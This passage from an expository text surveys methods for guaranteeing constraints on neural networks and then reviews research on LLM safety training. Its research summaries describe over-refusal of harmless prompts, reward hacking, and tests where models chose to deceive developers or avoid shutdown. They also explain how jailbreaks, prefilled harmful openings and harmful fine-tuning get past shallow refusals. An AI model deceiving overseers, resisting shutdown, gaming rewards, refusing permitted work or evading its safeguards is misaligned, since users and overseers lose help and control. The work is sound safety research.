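A repair loop relies on a verifier for its guarantee, and verifiers become too slow as networks grow. Developers can instead restrict the network so that a few simple computations cover the whole constraint region. This restriction lengthens training, lowers accuracy, or limits the kinds of rules they can enforce.

### A limit on the slope

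If the output can't change too fast, an example that meets the constraint with some margin also guarantees it for nearby inputs. Suppose a network's slope is at most 10, and at every example the output is at least 0.1 inside the limit. The output then stays within the limit for all inputs within 0.01 of an example, so 50 evenly spaced examples are enough to guarantee the constraint over an interval of length 1.

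If we measure distance by the largest change in any one input, each example with two inputs covers a square with sides of 0.02, so covering the unit square takes 50², or 2,500, examples. Covering the five-dimensional unit cube takes about 312 million. For an image of 784 pixels, the number of examples has more than 1,300 digits.

The developer can compute an upper bound on the slope from the trained weights. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, adding the absolute values of the slopes its neurons contribute gives such a bound. For the spiked vehicle controller, the sum is 1 + 40 + 80 + 40 = 161, although the true maximum slope is only 41. Using a bound about four times the true maximum requires about four times as many examples for a network with one input, and over 900 times as many for a network with five.

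The margin also makes the limit at the examples stricter than the rule. With a margin of 0.1, the vehicle may drive at no more than 0.2 at the examples, although the rule allows 0.3. Halving the margin narrows this gap, but it doubles the number of examples needed for a network with one input and multiplies it by 32 for a network with five.

### A margin that depends on the model

*Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines* (Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó, 2020) applies the same idea to kernel models, such as a weighted sum of bell curves. Every such function f has a norm, ‖f‖, which the developer can compute from the weights. The norm is larger for functions that are higher or bend more sharply. The outputs at two inputs can differ by at most ‖f‖ times a distance that depends only on the inputs and the shape of the bell curves. If the curves have a standard deviation of 1, that distance is about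 0.01 for two inputs that are 0.01 apart.

For the vehicle's speed limit, the ten distances 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.19 cover the region from 0 to 0.2. The tightened constraint at each of them is

f(x) + 0.01·‖f‖ ≤ 0.3.

A controller with a norm of 5 must therefore stay at or below 0.25 at these ten distances, while a smoother one with a norm of 2 may go up to 0.28. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó prove that any model that satisfies the tightened constraints also satisfies the original one on the whole region. The training problem is still convex, so standard software finds the best such model.

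The developer can also bound how much the margin raises the loss. The best loss possible under the real constraint is at least the loss from training without the margin on the same ten distances, and at most the loss from training with it. If these two losses are 0.040 and 0.043, the margin raises the loss by at most 0.003.

The method also works for constraints on slopes and curvature, so it can guarantee monotonicity. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó report state-of-the-art results on a task where a model estimates several percentiles at once and must keep them in order, so that the 90th percentile, for instance, never falls below the median. But the result applies to kernel models, not neural networks, and the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

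### Training on a computed bound

Interval bound propagation follows a whole range of inputs through a neural network, one layer at a time. Take the controller

f(x) = 0.1 + 1.5·ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.1).

Its speed rises from 0.1 at contact to 0.25 at distance 0.1 and then stays there, so it obeys the limit of 0.3. For distances from 0 to 0.2, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.2, and ReLU(x − 0.1) lies between 0 and 0.1. To bound the speed from above, take the top of the range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative:

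0.1 + 1.5 × 0.2 − 1.5 × 0 = 0.4.

This upper bound is valid but too high to prove that the controller is safe. It combines a value of ReLU(x) that occurs only at distance 0.2 with a value of ReLU(x − 0.1) that occurs only up to distance 0.1. If the developer divides the region into eight equal pieces and bounds each one separately, the highest bound is 0.2875, which is low enough to prove that the constraint holds.

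Certified training adds a penalty when the computed bound exceeds the limit. Gradient descent then changes the network until the simple bound is within the limit, usually without dividing the region. In the example, training could lower the first weight from 1.5 to 1, reducing the bound to 0.3. The speed at distance 0.1 would fall from 0.25 to 0.2, even though the original controller was already safe. In return, the developer can check the constraint with about as much computing as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

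Researchers have mostly used certified training for image classifiers that must give the same answer when the pixels change slightly. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares the leading methods. A search for bad inputs gives a loss that is at most the true worst case, and interval bounds give one that is at least the true worst case. One method, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted average of the two. Another, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a small box around the worst input found by the search. Both methods make the finished network easier to verify, but a verifier must still check it separately for each test image because neither training loss is a true upper bound.

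According to Kaulen and colleagues, certified networks are generally far less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks. They tuned each method automatically over the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and provable robustness, and often found better settings than the original papers had reported. After this tuning, the progress of recent years looked much smaller than claimed, especially for larger changes to the pixels. SABR generally did best where accuracy on unaltered images was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

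### Solving for the last layer

In *DeepSaDe*, Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) combine interval bounds with SaDe, their solver-based method for linear models. The last layer of a network is usually linear, and interval bounds give a box that contains every input this layer can receive. An SMT solver can therefore find weights for the last layer such that its output satisfies the constraint everywhere in the box. If the constraint depends on a particular input, such as a loan applicant's credit history, an extra connection carries that input unchanged to the last layer.

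Gradient descent trains the earlier layers. Each step changes the box and may break the guarantee, so DeepSaDe saves the network only just after a solver step. The solver makes training 10 to 500 times slower. On a task about household spending, DeepSaDe took about 28 hours, compared with 4 minutes for training with a penalty.

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, clip the output z of the large part of the network to a range before it reaches the linear last layer, so they don't have to bound the large part itself. Two much simpler models, such as linear ones, set the ends of this range for each input and are also trained.

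Suppose the last layer sets the speed to 0.1 + 0.5z, and the clip keeps z between 0 and 2x, where x is the distance. At distance 0.2, z is at most 0.4, so the speed is at most 0.3, and the maximum is lower at shorter distances. If the main network's output spikes to z = 10 at distance 0.125, the clip reduces z to 0.25 and the speed is 0.225.

To check the constraint, a solver looks for a distance in the region and a value of z in the clip's range that together break the limit. The check doesn't involve the main network, so that network's size doesn't matter. When the constraint, the clip and the last layer are all linear, the check takes polynomial time. It is conservative because it also includes values of z that the main network never produces.

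Now suppose a training step changes the last layer to 0.1 + 0.6z. The solver finds a violation at x = 0.2 and z = 0.4, where the speed would be 0.34. The algorithm changes 0.1 and 0.6 as little as possible to bring this speed down to 0.3, which gives about 0.066 + 0.586z. It makes one such correction after every training step. After training, it keeps making corrections until the solver finds no violation or it reaches a set number of attempts. The corrections apply only to a part of the network small enough for a solver to check. Francobaldi and Lombardi haven't proved that the algorithm always succeeds, but it did for every model in their experiments.

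A network trained on labels corrected to obey the rules can still break them. On artificial data with randomly chosen rules, such a network broke the rules on more than half of the test inputs in the worst cases. SMLE never broke them, though its accuracy was slightly lower overall. Another approach is to correct a network's answers after each prediction, but this can be slow. In a task where certain labels must not occur together, finding the closest allowed answer could make predictions about 8,000 times slower, while SMLE made them only about twice as slow.

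### Correcting the output

A constraint is easier to enforce in a final layer, because that layer runs on a specific input. It only has to make the output for that input satisfy the constraint, without searching or covering a region of inputs. The one-line cap on the vehicle's speed is an example.

*Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) applies the corner argument to several outputs instead of to the inputs. Its model, ConstraintNet, receives the corners of the allowed shape with each input. It computes a positive weight for each corner, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the corners, which can't lie outside the shape. With corners at 0 and 0.3, for example, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give a speed of 0.18. The allowed shape can change with every input, but something else has to supply it, such as a human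 expert, a rule-based program or a second network. Brosowsky and colleagues suggest using ConstraintNet for a controller that follows the vehicle ahead.

Min and Azizan (2024), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees*, work with the sides of the allowed shape. Their layer, HardNet, enforces rules of the form a·y ≤ b, where y is the list of outputs, and a and b may depend on the input. If the network's raw output breaks one such rule, the layer subtracts

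a × (a·y − b)/‖a‖²,

which moves the output to the nearest point that obeys the rule. In one of their examples, the first output must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, the raw outputs 3 and 5 miss this by 2, and the layer changes them to 4 and 4.

For several rules at once, let each row of a matrix A hold the coefficients of one rule, so that the rules together are Ay ≤ b. The corrected output is

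y* = y − A⁺·ReLU(Ay − b),

where A⁺ is a matrix for which A times A⁺ is the identity. Multiplying both sides by A gives Ay* = Ay − ReLU(Ay − b). Each broken rule therefore ends up exactly at its limit, and the left side of every other rule keeps its value. This proves the guarantee for any weights in the network. But A⁺ exists only if the rules are linearly independent, so there can't be more rules than outputs.

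HardNet doesn't always make the smallest correction. Suppose a vehicle has two outputs, a speed s and a turn t, with the rules s ≤ 0.3 and s + t ≤ 0.4. If the raw outputs are s = 0.5 and t = −0.2, only the first rule is broken. HardNet lowers the speed to 0.3, but it also changes the turn from −0.2 to 0 because it keeps s + t at 0.3. The smallest correction would lower the speed to 0.3 and leave the turn at −0.2.

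HardNet is active during training, so the network learns to produce outputs that are good after correction. This occasionally stalls training. If the raw speed is 0.5 and the right speed is 0.2, the layer outputs 0.3. A slightly lower raw speed would still give 0.3, so gradient descent gets no signal from this example. Min and Azizan say this is infrequent because other examples in the batch usually provide a signal. They also suggest starting training with an ordinary penalty and adding the layer later.

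### More rules than outputs

*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante Flores, Chen and Li, 2025) allows any number of linear constraints. The method first computes a "decision rule", a simple linear function of the input that satisfies all the constraints for every input in a known region. It does this through duality, much as Fung and colleagues did for linear classifiers. If the main network's output breaks a constraint, the final layer moves it in a straight line toward the decision rule's safe output and stops as soon as every constraint holds. For example, if the raw speed is 0.5, the safe speed is 0.1 and the constraints first hold at 0.3, the final layer outputs 0.3.

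In tests on planning electricity generation for power grids and choosing a portfolio of bonds, the method never broke a constraint. On average, its solutions were at most 1.3 percent worse than the optimum for the grids and 2.4 percent worse for the bonds. The safe output alone was 9 to 31 percent worse for the grids and 49 percent worse for the bonds. The network took 2 to 3 milliseconds per problem. A standard solver found the exact optimum faster on all but the two largest grids, so the network saves time only on large problems.

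*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends HardNet to any number of linear rules. For each group of rules no larger than the number of outputs, its layer moves the raw output to a point where all the rules in the group are exactly at their limits. It then discards the points that break any other rule and picks the nearest one left. A second trained network can shift these points along the boundary of the allowed shape, toward the position that best suits the task.

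With 10 rules and 2 outputs there are 55 groups, but the number can grow exponentially. On a problem with five outputs, CAffNet took about 1.3 seconds for 1,000 inputs, compared with about a thousandth of a second for a plain network. A version of CAffNet that tries fewer groups took about 45 percent less time.

Two further papers go beyond linear rules. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) corrects the output repeatedly, using a linear approximation of the constraint each time. Under certain regularity conditions, this brings the violation below any tolerance the developer chooses. *ShardNet* (2026) uses a second network, a classifier, to handle allowed sets made up of several separate pieces, such as "drive slower than 0.1 or faster than 0.2".

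| Method | Rules it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| DeepSaDe | "If the input meets condition P, the output meets condition C", when the solver can handle both conditions |
| SMLE | The same form, worked out so far for linear inequalities and for labels that must not occur together |
| ConstraintNet | The output stays in a shape with known corners, or in a sector of a circle |
| HardNet | Linear limits on the outputs, no more of them than there are outputs |
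| Decision rules | Any number of linear limits, for inputs from a known region |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear limits |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear limits, up to a small tolerance |
| ShardNet | The output lies in one of several flat-sided shapes |

All of these rules concern one input at a time. Monotonicity compares the outputs for two inputs, so a layer that corrects each output separately can't ensure it. Francobaldi and Lombardi name monotonicity as a possible extension of SMLE.

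### Do hard constraints cost accuracy?

Three of the papers compare their method with networks trained on a soft penalty. The models with hard constraints had no violations in any row of this table:

| Method | Task | Violations with a penalty | Result with a penalty | Result with a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSaDe | Household spending | Near 97% of examples | Squared error 30.5 | 38.4 |
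| DeepSaDe | Song genres | Near 42% of examples | Accuracy 82.5% | 80.1% |
| DeepSaDe | Ranking sushi | None on test data | Whole ranking right 4.1% | 11.1% |
| HardNet | Curve with forbidden zones | 205 of 401 test points | Squared error 2.36 | 0.16 |
| HardNet | Steering past two obstacles | 3.95 on average | Cost 480 | 519 |
| CAffNet | Curve with forbidden zones | Up to 0.007 | Squared error 0.0045 | 0.0020 |
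| CAffNet | Steering past three obstacles | 2.6% of constraints | Cost 438,000 | 862,000 |

The hard constraint improved the fit to both curves. The true curves avoid the forbidden zones, so the rule adds correct information, as Abu-Mostafa's hints do. HardNet had the most room to improve because its training data covered only inputs from −1.2 to 1.2, while the test ran from −2 to 2. The layer enforces the rule outside the range of the data, where a penalty on the training examples has little effect. The improvement with CAffNet is less certain because the errors varied between training runs by about as much as their average.

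One reason to expect this benefit is that moving an output to the nearest allowed point never takes it further from the right answer, provided the allowed set is convex and contains that answer. HardNet doesn't always choose the nearest point, so its correction can move an output further from the right answer. In the example with speed and turn, if the right answer is s = 0.3 and t = −0.3, the correction increases the distance to it from 0.22 to 0.30. The network can learn to compensate if it is trained with the layer in place.

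DeepSaDe lost accuracy on some tasks, probably because the interval bounds are loose and the search is difficult. The rules themselves don't explain the loss. As with SaDe, Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy only on examples that obey the rule, so a perfect model would have lost nothing. The largest loss came on a task with four handwritten digits that had to add up to more than 10. DeepSaDe read all four correctly in 6.6 percent of cases, compared with 23.9 percent for a network trained without the rule. On the sushi task, DeepSaDe did better than the penalty method, because a penalty strong enough to prevent violations outweighed the training data.

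The steering experiments don't show how much safety must raise a controller's cost, because nobody computed the lowest cost that a safe controller could achieve. The controllers trained with a penalty had lower costs partly because they broke the rules. In the CAffNet experiment, the penalty-trained controller shown hit an obstacle. In the HardNet experiment, the penalty-trained controllers appeared to miss the obstacles but broke safety rules that are stricter than avoiding contact, so some of HardNet's 8 percent higher cost may come from keeping extra distance from the obstacles.

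In principle, a hard constraint doesn't have to reduce accuracy when the right answers obey it. Min and Azizan, Constante Flores and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues each prove that, under mild conditions, their networks can approximate as closely as desired essentially any function that obeys the constraints. Like other theorems of this kind, these show that good parameters exist but don't guarantee that training will find them.

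Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the layer has to be present during training. When they added it to a controller trained without it, the simulated robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. A constraint added only at run time can keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from completing its task, which is a good reason to train with the constraint even when a line of code could enforce it.

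### What the guarantee assumes

In their impact statement, Zhao and colleagues write that the guarantee covers only the constraints the developer has specified, and only if some output can satisfy them all. It doesn't ensure that the constraints are complete or that the model of the system is accurate. They recommend independent validation and monitoring for any safety-critical use.

Two reasonable rules can conflict. Suppose the vehicle must drive at no more than 0.3 near an obstacle, but at no less than 0.4 when another vehicle is close behind. When both conditions hold, no speed satisfies both rules, so no output layer can produce one that does. The rules can also be incomplete. A speed limit for obstacles in front doesn't stop the vehicle from reversing into a wall.

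The steering experiments depend on a correct model of how the vehicle moves, which the developer uses to turn "don't hit the obstacle" into a linear limit on the next steering command. If the road is icy and the vehicle responds differently than the model predicts, it can still crash even when every command satisfies its limit.

The proofs also assume exact numbers, while computers round them. Francobaldi and Lombardi allow for the solver's tolerances but leave rounding errors in the network to future work. An output proved to be at most 0.3 might therefore be slightly higher in practice, though a small safety margin can usually cover the difference.

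The input must also contain whatever the rule refers to. Goyal and colleagues therefore exclude rules about moving objects in camera images. These rules face Salay and Czarnecki's grounding problem. Suppose a camera-guided vehicle gets its distances from a trained obstacle detector. If the detector reports 0.5 when the obstacle is at 0.1, the layer applies no speed limit.

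## Do safety examples constrain language models?

A computer can check whether a vehicle's speed exceeds 0.3, but there is no formula for whether a text explains how to make nerve gas. If a chatbot must never give that explanation, the constraint region contains every prompt that asks for it, in any language and any wording, and the allowed set contains every reply that doesn't give it. Nobody can write out either set, so developers train on examples of harmful requests and good replies, and a person or another language model judges whether a reply breaks the rule.

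The methods that prove a constraint don't apply directly to such a rule, because both solvers and final layers that correct the output require a condition on numbers. A developer could instead try to prove a condition on the grader, such as that its harm score stays below 0.5 for the model's reply to every prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ such prompts, and language models are far too large for today's verifiers. Even a successful proof would cover only the kinds of harm that the grader recognizes.

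A language model's output can also vary for the same prompt. The model writes one token at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually draws one at random. As in Ghosh and colleagues' network for the two-lane road, the last step gives every option a probability above zero. If the model can draw any token, every possible reply has some chance of appearing, including harmful ones. Wolf, Wies and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that some prompts can still elicit a behavior that training makes rare but doesn't remove.

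Graders make mistakes too. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader and checked some of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with 91 percent of 80 verdicts on whether a reply was harmful, and with 79 percent of 104 verdicts on whether a model had refused a harmless request. They picked hard cases to check, so the grader's overall error rate is probably lower. But if a grader always misses one kind of harmful reply, more tests won't reveal it, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound only on the rate of violations that the grader detects.

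### A few hundred refusals

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) measured how many safety examples it takes to make a model refuse harmful instructions. The researchers started from LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta that had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe replies. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe replies, most of which were refusals.

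Without the safety examples, 44 of the first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Bianchi and colleagues then scored harm with a second network, which they had trained on people's ratings of conversations. The average harm score started to fall with 100 safety examples and was substantially lower with 500 to 1,000 (about 2 to 5 percent of the training data). Scores on three standard question sets changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points, even with 2,000 safety examples. Two other models, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, gave similar results.

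The network that scored harm had learned only from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and it also gave high harm scores to helpful answers to harmless instructions. Bianchi and colleagues trained a second version with 2,000 helpful examples added. This version rated those answers as harmless, and the safety examples still lowered the harm scores.

Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues tested the models on 50 safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them as if they were dangerous. A refusal never breaks the safety rule, just as a vehicle that never moves never breaks the speed limit. The vehicle's speed limit also stops applying at exactly distance 0.2, while a language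 model has to infer the edge of the constraint region from examples. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training data had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Adding such requests with helpful answers is now standard practice, according to Irpan and colleagues.

The form of the examples also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues had rewritten their harmful requests from questions into instructions. A model trained on refusals of the original questions was safer than one trained without safety examples, but it followed harmful instructions more often than one trained on refusals of the instructions. A person would see the same rule in both versions, but the model learned it only partly from the questions.

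### Refusals that go deeper than the first words

In one of their tests, Bianchi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with "I am sorry" or "No". Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes these first words. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, with its base model. In harmful answers, the two models' predictions differed strongly at the first few tokens and much less after that.

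A model can look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. On a test set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The base model gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 percent when Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Training can make a harmful answer much less likely by lowering only the probability of its first token, because the probability of the whole answer is the probability of that token times the probability of the rest, given that token. If these are 0.1 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.09. Lowering the first to 0.0001 and leaving the second at 0.9 reduces this to 0.00009. At each step, the model's input is the prompt and the reply so far. The safety examples included almost no inputs in which the reply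 was already harmful, because people who write example answers don't start a harmful explanation and then refuse to finish it.

Qi and colleagues constructed such examples, each consisting of a harmful instruction, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They used 256 of them to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat. Half of the time, they left out the harmful beginning, and otherwise they cut it off after a random number of tokens between 1 and 100. The safety examples had a weight of 0.2 in the training loss. Ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, had a weight of 0.8 to keep the model as useful as before.

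They then tested the model against three kinds of attack. The new examples were designed for one kind, and its success rate fell from between 42 and 57 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. On the same 330 instructions, the success rates of the other two fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent and from 54.9 to 11.3 percent, so the examples also helped against attacks they didn't imitate, but less. Answer quality fell only slightly: a grader preferred the model's answers to an older model's in 49.5 percent of comparisons, down from 51.8 percent.

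*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar deepening from training in stages. It measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe reply at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Staged training also improved robustness against attacks that get past the first few tokens.

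### Teaching a model to ignore irrelevant text

Irpan and colleagues study cases where a model replies well to a plain prompt but badly to the same prompt with irrelevant text added. The added text might be the user's mistaken opinion, which the model then repeats (sycophancy), or a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop the model from refusing. Their method, consistency training, teaches the model to respond to both prompts in the same way, so it is an invariance hint, though it isn't called one.

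The hint took two forms. The first adds examples in which the model's own answer to the plain prompt becomes the training label for the altered prompt. Because the model writes the labels itself, they always match its current abilities and rules. The second adds a penalty term on the squared difference between the model's internal activations for the two prompts, which doesn't require any answers.

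For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues used only cases in which the model refused the plain prompt but answered the altered one, which left between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model. They then measured harmful replies on two sets of altered prompts, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. On two further sets, XSTest and WildJailbreak, the prompts look harmful but aren't, so the model should answer them. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

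| Training | Harmful replies, ClearHarm | Harmful replies, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Added examples | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Penalty on activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

The added examples removed most of the harmful replies but also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. The two harmless test sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, chosen to be difficult, so the percentages are imprecise and don't describe ordinary use. Other training settings led to fewer of these refusals but smaller safety gains. The researchers hadn't included any examples of answering harmless prompts. In a different model, Gemma 3 27B, added examples reduced harmful replies on ClearHarm from 76.4 to 11.0 percent. The share of harmless prompts it answered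 stayed at 93.0 percent on XSTest but fell from 97.1 to 89.4 percent on WildJailbreak.

Adding examples and adding a penalty were not equivalent here. When Irpan and colleagues trained a smaller model on the examples, its activations for the two prompts moved further apart. Training it with the penalty barely improved its ability to reproduce the plain answers. The results differed because training on examples measures the model's reply, while the penalty measures the computation that precedes it.

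The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy. With added examples, Gemma 3 27B resisted a wrong suggestion on 79.5 percent of questions, up from 67.8 percent, and its accuracy on unaltered questions didn't fall.

The hint is useful only if the model already behaves well on the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues point out that training can otherwise make the model consistently unsafe, so they removed such cases from the data. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that researchers had trained to misbehave in controlled ways. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but made sycophancy worse. Their best explanation is that the process that produces the labels shifts the mix of training data.

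### What later fine-tuning undoes

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own task, such as summarizing conversations. The new training loss measures only how well the model predicts the answers in the company's data. It includes no penalty for unsafe replies, so any change that improves the summaries lowers the loss, even if it also weakens the model's refusals.

Qi and colleagues measured this erosion on their 330 harmful instructions. They also tested a training loss that discourages changes to the first few tokens of a reply. The table shows the share of harmful replies after each kind of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the share was 1.5 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.8 percent for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT.

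| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary loss | Llama-2, constrained loss | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |

Fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens refusals more in some models than in others, and it barely weakened Gemma's. Fine-tuning on harmful examples with the ordinary loss removed nearly all the effect of safety training in both models.

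The constrained loss compares the new model with the original at every token. If Δ is the logarithm of the token's probability under the original model minus the logarithm under the new one, the loss for that token is

(2/β)·ln(1 + e^(βΔ)),

where β sets the strength of the constraint. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 2/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). This factor is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as the new model makes the token more likely. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was originally, the factor is about 0.02 for β = 2 and 0.89 for β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The first words of a reply can then barely change, while the later ones remain almost free to adapt.

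The constraint is still soft, because the factor never reaches zero. Llama-2 scored 37.4 percent in mathematics with the constrained loss and 41.7 percent with the ordinary one, but it lost less than two points on the other two tasks. Qi and colleagues suggest the constrained loss for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, because the company then controls the training loss. Anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can choose a different loss.

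Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data is simpler, since it needs no new loss. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, a model fine-tuned on 20,000 instructions was largely unsafe, and adding 500 to 1,000 refusals to the same instructions made it much safer. But they started from a model that had never learned to refuse, so their results show that a few percent of safety examples can teach refusals alongside another task, not how fully such examples restore refusals that a model has lost. They also found that too many safety examples cause over-refusal.

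Safety examples added before fine-tuning can also help. Qi and colleagues found that their model with the 256 added examples lost less of its safety than the original model did when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training, though often less completely than in the original.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning loss for models that write code. The loss preserves the original model's preferences among replies and reinforces its refusals. The paper also cites evidence that a model may still represent a request as harmful internally when it no longer refuses.

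*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) tested whether training a model in generally beneficial behavior makes that behavior last. The test used an alignment score, which measures how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. After harmful fine-tuning, the score fell by 0.08 for the trained model and by 0.36 for the model before that training. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the comparison can't rule out that ordinary reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

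### Safety data from the start

Another way to make safe behavior last is to include safety examples in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the web. Maini, Goyal and colleagues did this with models of 1.7 billion parameters in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). A classifier scored web texts from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and a language model rewrote the harmful ones as educational texts that explain the danger, conversations in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, or moral lessons. In a further version, the researchers scattered a warning tag through the harmful texts. When the model writes, it can then avoid continuations that make the tag likely.

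All the models later went through the same fine-tuning with refusals, after which almost none of them gave harmful replies. The differences appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them once more, on harmless mathematics problems:

| Pretraining data | Harmful replies after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web texts | 38.8% |
| Only the safest texts | 43.8% |
| Safest texts and educational rewrites | 33.6% |
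| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Removing harmful texts made the result worse, probably because the model then had no examples from which to learn how to handle them. Ghosh and colleagues' driving network had the same problem when the recorded driver never strayed near the edge of the track. Maini and colleagues credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but their figures show a larger reduction from the refusals (8.5 percentage points) than from the lessons (5.1). The size of each reduction may also depend on the order in which they added the data.

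When the tags were used only during fine-tuning, about 30 percent of replies were still harmful, so the timing seems to matter. Maini and colleagues are less clear about over-refusal. They mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction, but in their results they report no loss on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. The synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. They tested each model by having it choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

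The model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time without the synthetic documents and 9 percent with them. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data, without adding anything, reduced the figure to 31 percent. However, the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents per question. The better evidence comes from 1,503 other questions for which the researchers had written no documents, where the share of misaligned choices fell from 40 to 6 percent.

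The effect lasted through later fine-tuning for refusals and helpfulness. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures on the first set of questions were 34 percent without the documents and 9 percent with them. Average performance on seven general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples misbehaves more broadly. Choosing between two described actions is also much easier than behaving well in a long task, and Tice and colleagues warn against concluding that their method alone makes models robustly safe.

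According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a growing body of research finds that earlier safety training produces more robust models. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that later training can work nearly as well. After fine-tuning, their model made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time when they added the documents only in the final 1 percent of pretraining, compared with 13.2 percent when they added them throughout.

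Unlike a virtual example of the vehicle's speed limit, which expresses only that limit, a synthetic text can teach a language model things that nobody intended. A developer therefore can't tell whether synthetic training data are safe just by checking each example. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained models on artificial records of AI agents at work. The models still learned misalignment from the records after the harmful actions were removed, though they learned less of it from records that were harmless from the start. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also argues that unsafe behavior can arise from safe training data, based on an artificial medical world in which the researchers controlled everything the model read. It proposes adding training in which the model regularly reflects on safety.

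### Letting a model search for the training data

Choosing safety examples takes many rounds of trial and error, and researchers have begun to automate it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes a language model to correct a given safety failure with little human help. The agent reduced rates of sycophancy and political bias, among other failures.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data, try them on a model, and use the results on public safety benchmarks to improve the next attempt. The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Anthropic, Claude found fixes for all ten failures tested without reducing the model's general abilities. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap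 between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. With the agents' fixes, an original score of 60 out of 100, for instance, would rise to 94, so the model would still fail some test cases.

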